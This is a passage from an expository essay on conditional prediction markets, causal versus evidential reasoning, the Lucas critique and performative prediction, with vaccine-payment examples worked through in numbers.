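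Dynomight then changed the rules so that even the last price before the decision would be biased. Each day the organiser draws a number from 1 to 30. On a 1, the market closes at once and the organiser flips the higher-priced coin. On a 2, the organiser reveals which kind B is. On any other number, nothing happens. The close and the reveal are equally likely to come first, so if B has the higher price beforehand,

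U = 0.5 × 0.59 + 0.5 × (0.59 + 0.41U)

which gives about 74 cents. B therefore trades above A every day until the reveal, and if the close comes first, the organiser flips the worse coin. That costs only one percentage point here, but the error can be larger. If B has probability q of being all heads, the same equation gives a price of 2q / (1 + q), which is above 60 cents whenever q is above 43%. The market could choose a coin with a 45% chance of heads over one with 60%.

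### Hanson's reply

Hanson agrees that both coin markets are badly biased and that such prices shouldn't be taken at face value, but he disagrees about how much this matters for futarchy. The bias arises only when information comes out after traders set the price and someone then uses it to make the decision. If nothing new comes out between the price and the decision, the decision can't reveal anything that the price has left out.

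Hanson raised the problem in a talk in October 1999, long before these critiques, and his slides for a 2002 talk, *Conditional Markets*, list "decision selection bias" among the potential problems. His *Decision Selection Bias* illustrates it with a board deciding whether to dismiss a chief executive. Traders have only a rough idea of what the company would be worth with and without the executive, while the board knows both values exactly and picks the higher. The prices can then favour keeping the executive even when the traders' own information implies that dismissal would be better. Hanson built this example as a worst case, and finds the problem rare when he varies how the two values are related.

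His first remedy is to bring the decision-maker's information into the market by publishing it or letting insiders trade. If the authority's staff could trade on the booking data, prices in a slump would move towards 55% with the payment and 50% without it, and the gap between them would approach the payment's true effect of five percentage points.

The second is to fix the time of the decision. The authority should announce that it is about to decide, so that traders needn't worry about what it might learn later. Hanson also suggests measuring prices over a short, known period and paying more for information just before that period, to draw out what traders are holding back.

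When nobody knows when the decision will come, as in Dynomight's second coin game, Hanson would hold a market just before each possible decision with three options: coin A, coin B, or wait. The third option helps because B's high price partly reflected the chance to drop B if it turned out to be bad. If nothing forces an early choice, waiting for the reveal gives a 0.59 + 0.41 × 0.60 = 84% chance of heads. Once waiting has its own price, the contracts for flipping now can trade at 60 cents for A and 59 cents for B.

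Hanson also proposes that a futarchy randomly reject about 5% of the changes it would otherwise accept. This sacrifices less than adopting changes at random, and he expects it to give good estimates of what happens without a change. A reader asked whether the contract would have to apply only to random rejections, and in the slump example it would. If the authority randomly dropped 5% of the payments it was about to make, expected uptake across all cases without payment would fall only from 66% to 65.4%, because ordinary refusals would still greatly outnumber random ones. But 80% of the payments the authority wanted to make fall in slumps, whether or not the draw cancels them. Uptake after a random rejection is therefore 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 70 = 54%, which is the correct five points below the 59% after an adoption.

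### Later proposals and objections

Critics also doubt that letting the market decide removes the bias. If each trader knows a little about whether there is a slump, each can infer something about what the others know from the market's approval of a plan. A trader who wants to make money has to take that into account, even if no official has private information. Hanson accepts that theory is of limited use for behaviour this complex, and he hopes to run laboratory experiments.

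The evidence from actual markets is thin. In a second Manifold experiment, users played a match of rock paper scissors against one opponent and used market prices to choose their moves. They won 4–3, but random play would win such a match half the time, and the newsletter itself expresses doubt that this was a meaningful test.

Scott Alexander (2026), in *Mantic Monday*, suggested adding a second layer of markets for betting on what the conditional prices will be on the eve of the decision. In his example, the economy would grow three points more under the Democrats with or without an oil strike, but there is a 25% chance that someone strikes oil, which would help both the economy and the Republicans' chances of winning. Ordinary conditional prices favor the Democrats by only 1.4 points. By election eve everyone knows whether oil has been found, so the conditional prices that day differ by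 the full three points, and today's forecasts of those prices do too.

In the slump example, if the authority published its booking data the day before the vote, prices that day would be 55% and 50% in a slump, or 75% and 70% otherwise. Traders forecasting those prices would expect 65% and 60%, which are the causal figures. But if the authority kept the data secret, prices that day would be 59% and 66%, and forecasting them would only reproduce the bias. Alexander makes a similar concession about facts that bettors still don't know on the eve of the election.

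Randomising the decision works even when the information stays secret. Dynomight's 2022 version uses a 20-sided die. On a roll of 1 to 19, traders get their money back and the decision-maker chooses freely, using the market prices if they wish. On a 20, the bets count and a coin toss decides. The coin toss makes a slump equally likely with and without payment, so traders have reason to bet on 65% and 60%. According to *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021), randomising can also reward honest forecasting where always picking the top-priced option may not.

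*No, Futarchy Doesn't Have This EDT Flaw* (2025) proposes deciding at random only 0.1% of the time. Bets would count only in those cases, so traders would need rewards a thousand times larger, and a $10,000 subsidy would have to become $10 million. The post argues that an insurer could supply this for little more than $10,000, because it would pay out only one time in a thousand. Readers replied that traders would still lose the interest they could earn elsewhere on money tied up in bets that almost never count. The method also needs the decision-maker's consent, so someone who fears a lawsuit from Apple couldn't use it unless Apple agreed to decide by lottery whether to sue.

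### Evidential and causal decision theory

Philosophers have a parallel dispute about how people should choose. *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (2023) describes *causal decision theory* as judging an action by what the agent can expect to bring about, and *evidential decision theory* as judging it by the evidence it provides. In 1978 Allan Gibbard and William Harper expressed the difference as two kinds of expected utility. The evidential kind weights each outcome by its probability given the act, while the causal kind weights it by the probability that it would occur if the agent performed the act, using "would" statements like those Stalnaker and Lewis analysed. Gibbard and Harper defended the causal kind, and said the evidential kind measures how welcome the news of the act would be.

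Newcomb's problem shows the difference between what a choice causes and what it reveals. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has prepared a closed box and an open box that contains $1,000. The closed box contains $1 million if the predictor expected you to take only that box, and nothing if the predictor expected you to take both. If you take only the closed box, your expected winnings are 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. If you take both, they are 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000. Evidential decision theory therefore recommends taking only the closed box. Causal decision theory recommends taking both, because the money is already in place and the open box adds $1,000 whatever the closed box contains.

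The evidential calculation uses P(Y | X), so the choice changes the probability of what the predictor did earlier. The causal calculation uses P(Y | do(X)), which doesn't change that probability. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) represents the two calculations as different operations on the same causal diagram. The slump corresponds to the predictor's action, because the authority's choice is evidence of a slump but doesn't cause one.

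Philosophers still disagree about whether causal or evidential decision theory is right. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) reject both. They argue that the causal theory does worse than their own in Newcomb's problem, and that the evidential theory does worse than theirs in the smoking lesion problem, where a lesion causes both cancer and a liking for cigarettes.

The authority doesn't have to settle this, because its board already knows whether there is a slump. In a slump, an evidential decision theorist on the board would compare 55% with 50% and vote to pay, just as a causal one would. The misleading comparison of 59% with 66% arises only for someone who sees the decision but not the booking data. A reader of the 2025 post on randomising argued that the two theories normally agree about everyday choices and differ only in cases like Newcomb's, whereas evidential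 and causal markets differ in everyday cases too. The reader concluded that the theories' names may be poor labels for the markets.

### An advisor that knows what the decision-maker knows

The same reasoning shows when an advisor can stop worrying about the distinction. Let K stand for everything the advisor knows before the decision. If K includes every common cause of the decision and the outcome, then

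P(Y | X, K) = P(Y | do(X), K)

because adoption has nothing left to reveal about the outcome beyond what K already contains. With the booking data, the advisor gets 55% and 50% in a slump on either reading. These figures are also more useful to the board than the causal averages of 65% and 60%, which mix in a season that the board knows it isn't having.

An advisor that knows everything the decision-maker knows can usually separate a plan's effects from what its adoption reveals, but a decision can also depend on things the decision-maker is unaware of. Suppose well-run authorities are better both at getting payment schemes approved and at running clinics. Adoption would then be a sign of good clinics, even if no board member had thought about the connection. The payment would look more effective than it is, even to an advisor with access to all the board's papers.

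Evidential decision theorists have faced a version of this problem. Ellery Eells argued that a common cause can influence a choice only through the agent's beliefs and desires, so agents who know their own beliefs and desires learn nothing more about that cause from the choice itself. Evidential and causal decision theory would then agree even in Newcomb's problem. *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* examines Simon Huttegger's later version of the argument, in which agents keep updating their beliefs as they deliberate. The paper finds that this version needs further, questionable assumptions, especially in a case where a man tries to escape Death, who has predicted which city he will flee to. An advisor has a harder task than Eells's agent because it has to learn someone else's beliefs and desires.

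Complete knowledge can also make the conditional probability undefined. If the advisor knows that there is no outbreak and that the cautious authority never pays without one, the probability of payment is zero, so the probability of high uptake given payment is zero divided by zero. The causal question still has an answer, 76% in the earlier table, but the advisor needs a model of how payments work to find it, because the records contain no case in which the authority paid without an outbreak.

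### What an AI may infer from adoption

A language model learns largely from text about things that happened. In that text, authorities that pay residents usually have a reason, which is often reported alongside the payment. A model that treats "the authority pays 200 kronor" as a fact about the world may therefore infer that uptake is poor or that reminders have already failed. Either inference would make its forecast too low. It might also infer that experts had approved the scheme or that the authority was unusually competent, which could make the forecast too high.

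Unusual plans can make such errors larger, depending on how much more likely the plan is in one set of circumstances than in another. In the slump example, the authority is four times as likely to pay in a slump as in a normal season. Suppose instead that it is 40 times as likely, paying 8% of the time in a slump and 0.2% of the time otherwise. The probability of a slump given payment is then 0.08 / 0.082, or about 98%, and expected uptake given payment falls to 55.5%, even though paying still raises uptake by five points.

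Some of what an advisor can infer from a plan's adoption belongs in the answer, because the plan requires or causes it. If the authority must close clinics at weekends to pay residents, the forecast should include the closures. It should leave out a slump that began before the board met if the plan's adoption is the only evidence of it.

The authority can check for this mistake by asking the advisor how likely it is that uptake was already slumping last month, then asking again supposing that the authority pays next month. Next month's payment can't cause last month's slump, so a forecast of the payment's effect should use the same probability both times. If the probability rises from 50% to 80%, the advisor is treating the decision as evidence of a slump. The authority can then share its booking data, or ask the advisor to suppose that a coin toss decides whether it pays. The coin toss is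 the less reliable fix, because the advisor might draw conclusions about an authority that sets policy by coin toss.

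## How people adapt once a policy is in force

Even a correct causal estimate can go out of date, because the effect of a plan depends partly on what people expect. The participants in the Swedish trial had no reason to expect 200 kronor until the researchers offered it. Residents who have seen their authority pay once may respond differently to the next campaign, whether or not that campaign pays.

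Suppose, with invented figures, that everyone needs a new dose each autumn and that 70% of residents normally get one. The first time the authority pays, nobody expects it, and uptake rises to 75%. The authority then starts paying in about half of all years, without announcing which in advance. In the years it doesn't pay, some residents miss the campaign because they are waiting for an offer, which lowers uptake by four points.

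| | First campaign | Second campaign | Gain over both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No payments | 70% | 70% | 0 |
| A surprise payment in the first | 75% | 70% | 5 points |
| A payment in the first, when residents have come to expect payments | 75% | 66% | 1 point |

With 100,000 eligible residents, the paid campaign costs 15 million kronor in both the second and third rows. Each extra vaccination costs 3,000 kronor when the payment is a surprise, but 15,000 once residents expect payments. An analyst who compared paid and unpaid years in the third row would find a gap of nine points and might recommend paying more often, although four of those points come from the drop in vaccination that the payments cause in unpaid years.

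### The Lucas critique

In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), the economist Robert Lucas argued that this kind of problem undermined the statistical models economists used to compare government policies. Such a model predicts the next state of the economy from its present state, the policy, random shocks and a set of *parameters*, numbers that economists estimate from past data. One parameter might be the share of any extra income that households spend. To compare policies, an analyst runs the model with each one and keeps the parameters the same.

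Lucas objected that a model's parameters summarise people's decisions, which depend on what people expect. For example, households spend more of any extra income if they expect it to last. A policy that changes expectations therefore changes the parameters too, so Lucas wrote them as θ(λ) instead of a fixed θ, where λ describes the policy rule. A model can forecast very well under the old rule and still wrongly predict the effects of a new one.

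Household spending shows how this happens. In Lucas's example, people spend a fixed share of what they consider their lasting income. Because incomes fluctuate, they treat part of any rise as temporary and adjust their spending gradually, and an economist who observes them will correctly record a gradual response. Suppose the government then announces a permanent supplement of 1,000 kronor a month. With illustrative values in Lucas's formulas, households that believe the announcement spend 900 kronor more a month from the start, while the relation estimated from their past spending predicts an increase of 387 in the first year, 592 in the second and 715 in the third. The prediction eventually approaches 900, but Lucas showed that if the supplement keeps growing, the error may never disappear.

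His example about business investment is closer to the vaccine payments. An investment tax credit lets a firm deduct part of the cost of new equipment from its tax bill. Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had estimated the effects of such credits by treating every change as permanent. But a credit meant to fight recessions works by being temporary, because firms then hurry to buy while it lasts. Lucas supposed that a credit that is off this year comes on next year with probability q, and that one already on stays on with probability p. When the credit comes on, the extra capital that firms want is proportional to

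1 + r + (q − p)(1 − δ)

where r is the annual cost of capital and δ the annual rate at which equipment wears out. Lucas used 0.14 and 0.15. A credit that firms never expect, but that stays for good once it arrives (q = 0, p = 1), gives 0.29. One that lasts a year and then stays away for five years on average (q = 0.2, p = 0) gives 1.31, about 4.5 times as much. Lucas thought the ratio would be somewhat smaller if firms took longer than a year to adjust.

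A government gains even less than 1.31 by introducing the on-and-off credit, because while the credit is off, firms hold back investment in case it returns, like the residents who wait for 200 kronor. This lowers the capital firms want by q(1 − δ) = 0.17 on the same scale.

Lucas was mainly arguing against the belief that governments could permanently reduce unemployment by accepting higher inflation. In his model, sellers produce more when prices rise faster than they expected, because each seller mistakes part of the general rise for higher demand for its own product. Past data will then show output rising with inflation. But once sellers expect the higher inflation, output returns to normal. Many Keynesian economists doubted that such shifts in expectations explained why unemployment and inflation both rose in the 1970s. Lucas's argument shows that a model can fail when policy changes,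 but an advisor has to work out the size of the error case by case.

### Surprises and announced rules

Lucas concluded that economists can hope to forecast responses only to policies that people understand. If the authority decides each year without explanation, residents have to guess what it will do next, and an advisor has to guess what they expect. If the authority announces that it will pay every autumn, or only during outbreaks, the residents and the advisor can expect the same thing. Lucas drew the political lesson that governments have to be open with citizens about policy if they want to predict how citizens will respond.

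Announcing a rule doesn't completely remove the difficulty. Grossman's *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy* discusses an argument by Cooley, LeRoy and Raymon that Lucas's approach is open to his own critique. People can also form expectations about changes to the rules. Residents who have watched the authority abandon two earlier schemes may not believe that a third will last.

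*What Can Time-Series Regressions Tell Us About Policy Counterfactuals?* (McKay and Wolf, 2023) shows that economists can sometimes estimate the effect of a new rule without data from a time when people lived under it and without a full model of how people make decisions. The method uses *policy shocks*, which are moves by a central bank that depart from its usual rule. Some shocks change today's interest rate, while others are news about future rates.

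Suppose oil prices jump, and the central bank raises interest rates by 1 point this year and keeps them 0.5 points higher next year. Inflation is 2 points higher this year and 1 point higher next year. What would inflation have been if the bank had left rates alone? The table gives made-up figures for the effects of two policy shocks that economists have measured on other occasions.

| Policy shock | Rates this year | Rates next year | Inflation this year | Inflation next year |
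|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise rise today | +1 | 0 | −0.2 | 0 |
| News today of a rise next year | 0 | +1 | −0.2 | −0.2 |

One surprise rise plus half the news shock reproduces the bank's response to the oil shock. Together they lower inflation by 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3 points this year and 0.1 points next year. Removing their effects leaves inflation 2.3 points higher this year and 1.1 points higher next year.

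An older method, from Christopher Sims and Tao Zha, uses only the first kind of shock. It cancels this year's rate rise with one surprise and next year's with another. In this example, it gives 2.2 points for this year and 1.1 for next year. This year's figure is too low because people in the calculation still expect high rates next year. McKay and Wolf apply all their shocks on the first day, so people expect the new policy from the start.

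Their method depends on two strong assumptions. The first is that people respond only to current and expected interest rates, not to the reasons behind them. This fails if the central bank knows more than the public, because people then also infer the bank's beliefs from a rate rise, much as they can infer a slump from a vaccine payment. The second is linearity, meaning that doubling a shock doubles its effect and that effects are the same in good times and bad. McKay and Wolf therefore consider the method suitable for comparing responses to booms and recessions, but not for changes such as a new inflation target.

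The method also needs a lot of evidence. In general, matching any path of interest rates over 20 quarters takes 20 different shocks. Researchers usually have only a few, so they choose the mixture that comes closest to the new rule. McKay and Wolf tried this with two well-known series of US policy shocks, one short-lived and one more gradual, to study how the economy would respond to a setback in investment technology. They could closely approximate several rules, including a target for nominal GDP (total output at current prices). They couldn't approximate a fixed interest rate, because rates still fell too far in their best mixture. The successful approximations worked partly because the setback was brief, since a longer one would have required evidence on more persistent changes in rates.

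To use this method, the health authority would need to know how residents respond to both surprise payments and payments announced in advance. The Swedish trial covers only surprise payments. The method also assumes that the effects of separate payments can be added together, which is doubtful here. If the authority announces a payment for November, some residents will postpone an October visit. They would have no reason to wait if it paid in both months, but adding the two separate effects would still count the delay.

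Whether a government announces its plans can change which plan looks best. Kitagawa and Martinalli (2026), in *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics*, consider a US policymaker choosing two years of interest rates at the start of 2006. If the policymaker acts through surprises and treats the estimated effects as exact, the recommended rates are much higher than the actual ones. If the policymaker announces the path first, the recommended path changes shape and sign. The unannounced plan also needs large surprises for several quarters in a row, and the public would probably start to expect them. Allowing for uncertainty in the estimates leads to steadier advice, with an initial rise and then a partial cut in both cases.

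### What official forecasts take as given

Official forecasters make some of these assumptions explicit. Four times a year, each participant in the Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee projects output, unemployment and inflation. Kitagawa and Martinalli point out that each projection assumes the interest-rate path that the participant considers appropriate. If one participant projects inflation of 2% and another 2.5%, they may disagree about how the economy works, or only about what rates should be. Someone choosing between two interest-rate paths would need every participant's projection for both.

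The US Congressional Budget Office estimates what bills would cost against a baseline in which current laws generally stay in place. Its conventional estimates include many changes in behaviour but leave out effects on the overall size of the economy. An estimate for a bill that pays people $20 to get vaccinated would count the people who come for the money but not the extra output from fewer sick days. An advisor to the health authority could state its assumptions just as explicitly by forecasting 75% uptake "if residents do not expect further payments".

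### From a trial to a whole region

Expanding a scheme can change its effect even if expectations stay the same. One reason is *spillovers*, which are effects on people who don't receive the offer. In a small trial, a paid participant might bring an unpaid friend from the control group, which would make the payment look less effective than it is. At full scale, the spillovers may be harmful. Suppose clinics can vaccinate only 73,000 of the 100,000 residents within 30 days. A few hundred extra visitors in a trial would hardly affect the queues, but paying everyone could raise uptake from 70% to at most 73%.

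Prices can change too. A trial can hire a few nurses at the going wage, while a national scheme may have to raise wages to find enough of them. A study of schools in Kenya found signs of this problem, and evidence that the same plan can work differently depending on who carries it out.

In *Experimental evidence on scaling up education reforms in Kenya* (2018), Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues studied a plan to give crowded primary schools an extra teacher on a fixed-term contract. Earlier trials in Kenya and elsewhere had found that such teachers improved learning. The researchers randomly divided 192 government schools into three groups of 64, which got either no extra teacher, one through the Ministry of Education, or one through the charity World Vision Kenya. Both providers used the same contracts and timetable. The programme ran from June 2010 to October 2011, and the same team tested pupils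 in English and mathematics in all three groups.

After adjusting for schools' earlier test scores, Bold and colleagues found that the charity's teachers raised results by 0.184 standard deviations, enough to move a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 57th percentile. The ministry's teachers raised them by 0.021, which is indistinguishable from zero. Without the adjustment, the figures are 0.153 and 0.124, and the gap nearly disappears, because the ministry's schools happened to have higher scores at the start. Bold and colleagues checked the random draw and the test data, concluded that the imbalance was due to chance, and preferred the adjusted figures. That choice is reasonable, but the contrast between the two providers depends on it and is therefore less secure than it first appears.

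Teachers' expectations may explain part of the difference. In October 2010, before the trial had finished, the government hired 18,000 contract teachers across the country. The teachers' union demanded permanent jobs for them, and within a year the government agreed. The contracts were supposed to motivate teachers by tying renewal to performance. But according to J-PAL's *The Effect of a Contract Teacher Program Scale-up on Student Learning*, teachers in the ministry's group were less likely than those in the charity's group to believe that renewal depended on performance. The same contract could therefore have given them a weaker incentive.

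The charity and the ministry also ran the programme differently. J-PAL reports that the charity's teachers were present 72.7% of the time and were paid about two months late, while the ministry's were present 62.8% of the time and were paid about three months late. Both providers had trouble filling posts. Offering $121 a month instead of $67 made a post about 12 percentage points more likely to be filled in a given month, and Bold and colleagues warn that a shortage of willing teachers could limit a cheap national programme. The national scheme paid about $135 a month.

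The ministry got good results from some versions of the plan. The best raised test scores by 0.53 standard deviations, though only four schools tried it. It combined higher pay and central hiring with training for parents' committees to oversee the teacher, but the national programme dropped the training. Bold and colleagues compared two ways of running a pilot while the national expansion was under way. They didn't measure the effect of the expansion itself, because they had no test results for the 18,000 teachers' pupils.

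An estimate from a university trial may be too high for the health authority if the authority's payments arrive months late, or if residents doubt they will arrive at all.

### Learning from records of past policies

An AI trained on past policies can run into the same problem as the models Lucas criticised. *DSGE as a Structured World Model* (Xu, 2026) tested this in simulated economies, where the correct answer is available even for policies nobody has tried. It used dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) models, in which households and firms look ahead and adjust to random shocks and to policy. Xu trained neural networks on data from an economy under one policy, then tested them under extreme shocks and different policy rules. The networks matched the economy well in familiar conditions, but under extreme shocks their errors were up to about 40 times as large.

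When Xu also trained the same networks on simulated data from rare events and alternative policies, errors under extreme shocks roughly halved. Errors under new policy rules fell by a factor of between 10 and 280 in cases where the rule led the economy into unfamiliar conditions. But the same kind of simulator produced both the training data and the correct answers. If its theory of how people respond is wrong, an AI trained on it will learn the wrong response. *Grounding Large Language Models in DSGE Simulators for Policy Generation and Forecasting* (Dubey, Gupta and Agarwal, 2026) also depends on simulators. It has a language model choose policies in six simulated economies and judges them by the results, which can expose advice that merely sounds sensible.

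Epidemic models must account for behaviour too, because people become more careful as cases rise. *SL-BiLEM* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) multiplies a disease's basic rate of transmission by three factors, for official restrictions, media coverage and voluntary caution. In an invented example, the factors are 0.8, 0.9 and 0.7, so transmission is 0.504 of its basic rate. Lifting all restrictions raises the first factor to 1, which increases transmission by 25% if nothing else changes. But if people respond to the greater danger and the caution factor falls to 0.6, transmission is 0.54 of its basic rate, a rise of only 7%.

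The model uses case counts to estimate how caution responds to risk, with constraints such as not letting caution fall as perceived risk rises. When a policy change altered the pattern of the data, its forecasting error grew by 53%, compared with 1,142% for the neural networks that Wang and colleagues tested alongside it. They tested its forecasts on three real outbreaks, but tested its predictions for alternative policies only on artificial data. Caution in the model depends on recent cases and current restrictions, not on what people expect the government to do next, so the model could not represent a resident waiting for a payment.

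An advisor therefore needs records of what people expected as well as what the authority did. An advisor that learns from the region that pays in about half of all years will find the nine-point gap between paid and unpaid campaigns, and may forecast that region's uptake very well. But in a neighbouring region that has never paid, a first payment would add only five points. To tell the two regions apart, the advisor needs to know whether residents had received payments before, whether the authority announced them in advance, and how long people thought the scheme would last. If no region has announced a permanent scheme, more records of surprise payments won't show how residents would respond to a permanent one. The advisor would need a theory of why people wait, or a new trial in which participants know about future payments from the start.

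## When the answer changes the outcome

Residents can also form expectations from the advisor's forecast. If the authority publishes a prediction that most people will get vaccinated, some residents may decide to get vaccinated too, while others may decide that enough people are already protected. Either reaction changes the uptake that the authority predicted. An answer is a *performative answer* if publishing it changes the probability of what it predicts.

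### Doubts about public prediction

The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that this problem made economic forecasting impossible. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) summarises his reasoning that any forecast with enough authority and reach would cause economic activity that changed the outcome, invalidating the forecast. Morgenstern thought the problem affected predictions about society in general, but not predictions of natural events.

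The philosopher Karl Popper discussed the same difficulty in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) and called a prediction's influence on the predicted event the "Oedipus effect". In one of his examples, traders hear a forecast that share prices will rise for three days and then fall, so they sell on the third day. This makes the fall come early, and the forecast is wrong.

In 1948, the sociologist Robert Merton gave the name *self-fulfilling prophecy* to a prediction that causes itself to come true. For example, a false rumour that a sound bank is insolvent leads depositors to withdraw their money, and the withdrawals ruin the bank. Predictions can also be *self-defeating*, meaning that they cause themselves to be incorrect.

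A prediction can have these effects even if the people it concerns never see it, because somebody else may act on it. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, describe a bank that predicts an applicant will default and so charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. They also describe a hospital that predicts which patients will soon be readmitted and gives them extra care, which prevents some of the readmissions. Someone comparing the predictions with the results could overrate the bank's model and underrate the hospital's.

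### Why some announced value comes true

In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied to Morgenstern. All three accepted that publishing a forecast changes the outcome, and asked whether some forecast would still come true after causing that change. Grunberg and Modigliani studied prices, while Simon studied election forecasts, which can draw voters towards the predicted winner or the predicted loser.

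The *reaction function* R gives the outcome that would follow each answer that might be announced. A *self-consistent answer* p is one that is still true after it has been announced, so p = R(p), which mathematicians call a fixed point. The three economists showed that one exists if the reaction function is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the answer never makes the outcome jump.

For a single quantity, a graph shows why. The horizontal axis shows the forecast, from 0% to 100%, and the vertical axis shows the uptake that follows, on the same scale. A diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right marks every point where the two are equal. The reaction function starts on or above the diagonal at the left edge, because uptake can't be less than 0%, and ends on or below it at the right edge, because uptake can't be more than 100%. If the curve has no gaps, it must meet the diagonal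 somewhere, and the forecast at that point comes true. For forecasts of several quantities at once, the proof uses a more general result, Brouwer's fixed point theorem.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the authority is paying residents and that uptake is 65% if it publishes no forecast. Residents are more willing to come when they expect others to, so if the authority publishes a forecast p, uptake becomes

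R(p) = 37.5% + 0.5p

If the advisor works out that 65% of residents will come and the authority publishes that number, 70% come. The 65% forecast was correct only if no forecast was published. If the authority publishes 70% instead, 72.5% come. The only published forecast that comes true is 75%, the solution to p = 37.5% + 0.5p, where p is the published forecast.

A self-consistent answer can exist even when people react against forecasts. Suppose that high forecasts make residents complacent, and uptake is 90% minus half the forecast. A forecast of 70% then defeats itself, because only 55% come, but a forecast of 60% comes true. Looking back on the debate in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, Grunberg (1986) concluded that at least one correct public prediction exists in principle in most self-defeating cases. There may also be several correct predictions, and the 1954 argument doesn't settle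 which one the forecaster should choose.

The argument also gives no method for finding the right value. An authority that has published one forecast knows one point on the reaction function and has to guess the rest. In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) extended the analysis to markets under uncertainty and found a theoretical limit. Even in otherwise well-behaved economies, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

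### When no single forecast is correct

Continuity is a reasonable assumption for 100,000 residents, but a much worse one for a board that follows a single cut-off. Each resident may change their mind at a different forecast level, so a slightly higher forecast sways only a few more people.

This example ignores the effect of forecasts on residents and assumes that the authority pays only if the forecast is below 62%. Uptake is 65% with the payment and 60% without it, so any forecast below 62% is too low and any forecast of 62% or more is too high. No forecast is correct, however much the advisor knows. In the drawing, the line drops from 65% to 60% when the forecast reaches 62%, jumping over the diagonal without touching it.

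Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, give a similar example from the Covid-19 pandemic. A forecast of many cases turns out wrong if it makes a government impose social distancing that prevents those cases. A forecast of few cases is also wrong, because the government then does nothing and many people are infected. They call this the prophet's dilemma. The advisor can avoid it by giving a separate prediction for each action, such as "65% if you pay and 60% if you don't".

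The advisor can also choose the forecast partly at random. Perdomo (2025) proved in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that a forecaster can always achieve a form of calibration this way, even when reactions jump, and can learn to do so efficiently from data. For the board with the cut-off, the advisor could announce just under 62% with probability 0.4 and exactly 62% with probability 0.6. Average uptake would be 0.4 × 65 + 0.6 × 60 = 62%, which matches the average forecast.

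This doesn't help the authority much, though, because each forecast is off by three points when the authority pays and by two when it doesn't. The advisor's random draw also determines whether residents get paid.

Perdomo shows that calibrated forecasts can be as uninformative as possible when they affect the outcome. In his example, an event's probability is one percentage point above the forecast if the forecast is 50% or less, and one point below it otherwise. A forecaster who mixes 50% with a number just above it is calibrated for practical purposes, but has an expected Brier score of about 0.25. A forecaster who always announces 0% gets a better score, 0.01, because the event then happens only 1% of the time.

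### Stability and optimality

In 2020 Juan Carlos Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic, Celestine Mendler-Dünner and Moritz Hardt brought the problem into machine learning under the name *performative prediction*. Their framework covers models that make a separate prediction for each person. Using such a model can change both people's outcomes and the facts about them that the model relies on. For example, loan applicants may change what they report to get a better credit score.

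They distinguished two ways for a model to be good. Write D(θ) for the data that result from using model θ, and call a model's average penalty on some data its loss. A model θ* is *performatively stable* if no other model would have a lower loss on the data that θ* produced:

loss of θ* on D(θ*) ≤ loss of θ on D(θ*), for every θ

It is *performatively optimal* if no other model would have a lower loss on the data which that other model would itself produce:

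loss of θ* on D(θ*) ≤ loss of θ on D(θ), for every θ

The only difference is in the last term. When the answer is a single published uptake figure and the loss is the Brier score, the stable answer is the self-consistent one. If the authority announces 75% and 75% of residents come, no other figure would have fitted those results better. The authority can check this from its own records. To check whether the figure is optimal, it would need to know how many residents would have come if it had published other figures. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data they produce give no reason to change them, even if another model would do better.

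Organisations usually deal with changing data by *retraining*, which means refitting the model to the latest results. An authority that always published the previous campaign's uptake would announce 65%, 70%, 72.5%, 73.75% and so on, halving the distance to 75% each time. The 2020 paper proved that retraining converges to a stable model if the model's influence on the data is small enough compared with how sharply the loss rises around its minimum. In the uptake example, this means that one extra point in the forecast must move uptake by less than one point.

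When the reaction function is a straight line, three successive forecasts are enough to find the stable one, as Hardt (2026) shows in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*. The forecast rose by 5 points, from 65 to 70, and then by 2.5, to 72.5, so the strength of the feedback is 2.5 / 5 = 0.5. The part of uptake that doesn't depend on the forecast is 70 − 0.5 × 65 = 37.5, and the stable forecast is 37.5 / (1 − 0.5) = 75. This works only if residents react the same way every time. If snow or an outbreak also changes uptake between campaigns, the ratio no longer isolates the effect of the forecast.

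Hardt also shows that retraining can settle under much stronger feedback if the training penalises large predictions, but this makes the predictions less accurate. With a penalty half as heavy as the one for errors, the authority's forecasts would settle at 37.5%, and 56.25% of residents would then come. That would be a bad forecast of uptake, but a video platform that only needs to rank videos by quality could accept similar errors, because the predictions stay proportional to the part of the outcome that the model doesn't influence.

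Without such a penalty, strong feedback makes stable models hard to find. According to *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026), once a model's influence passes a threshold, computing a stable model is in general as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in a game where no player can gain by changing only their own. Computer scientists doubt that any efficient method exists for finding one. When reactions change abruptly, a stable model may not exist. For example, if the authority with the 62% cut-off published its latest uptake figure each time, the figure would alternate between 65% and 60% forever.

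In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) avoid both obstacles by choosing among models at random. They take any learning method whose average loss approaches that of the best fixed model in hindsight, run it for many rounds, and draw at random from the models it produced. The resulting mixture becomes stable however people react. But a stable mixture, like a calibrated random forecast, may still be a poor guide to any particular campaign.

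Optimal models are usually harder to find than stable ones. Most research has concentrated on stability, and *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) notes that optimality requires much stricter conditions. Kim and Perdomo point out in *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (2023) that without any assumptions about how people react, the only way to find the best model is to try them all. They make progress on a narrower problem where predictions change people's outcomes but not the facts about them. Given data from an experiment that assigned decisions at random, they can learn one model that supports near-optimal decisions for many different goals. An authority that had randomised its offers would have such data.

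### How accuracy can reward steering

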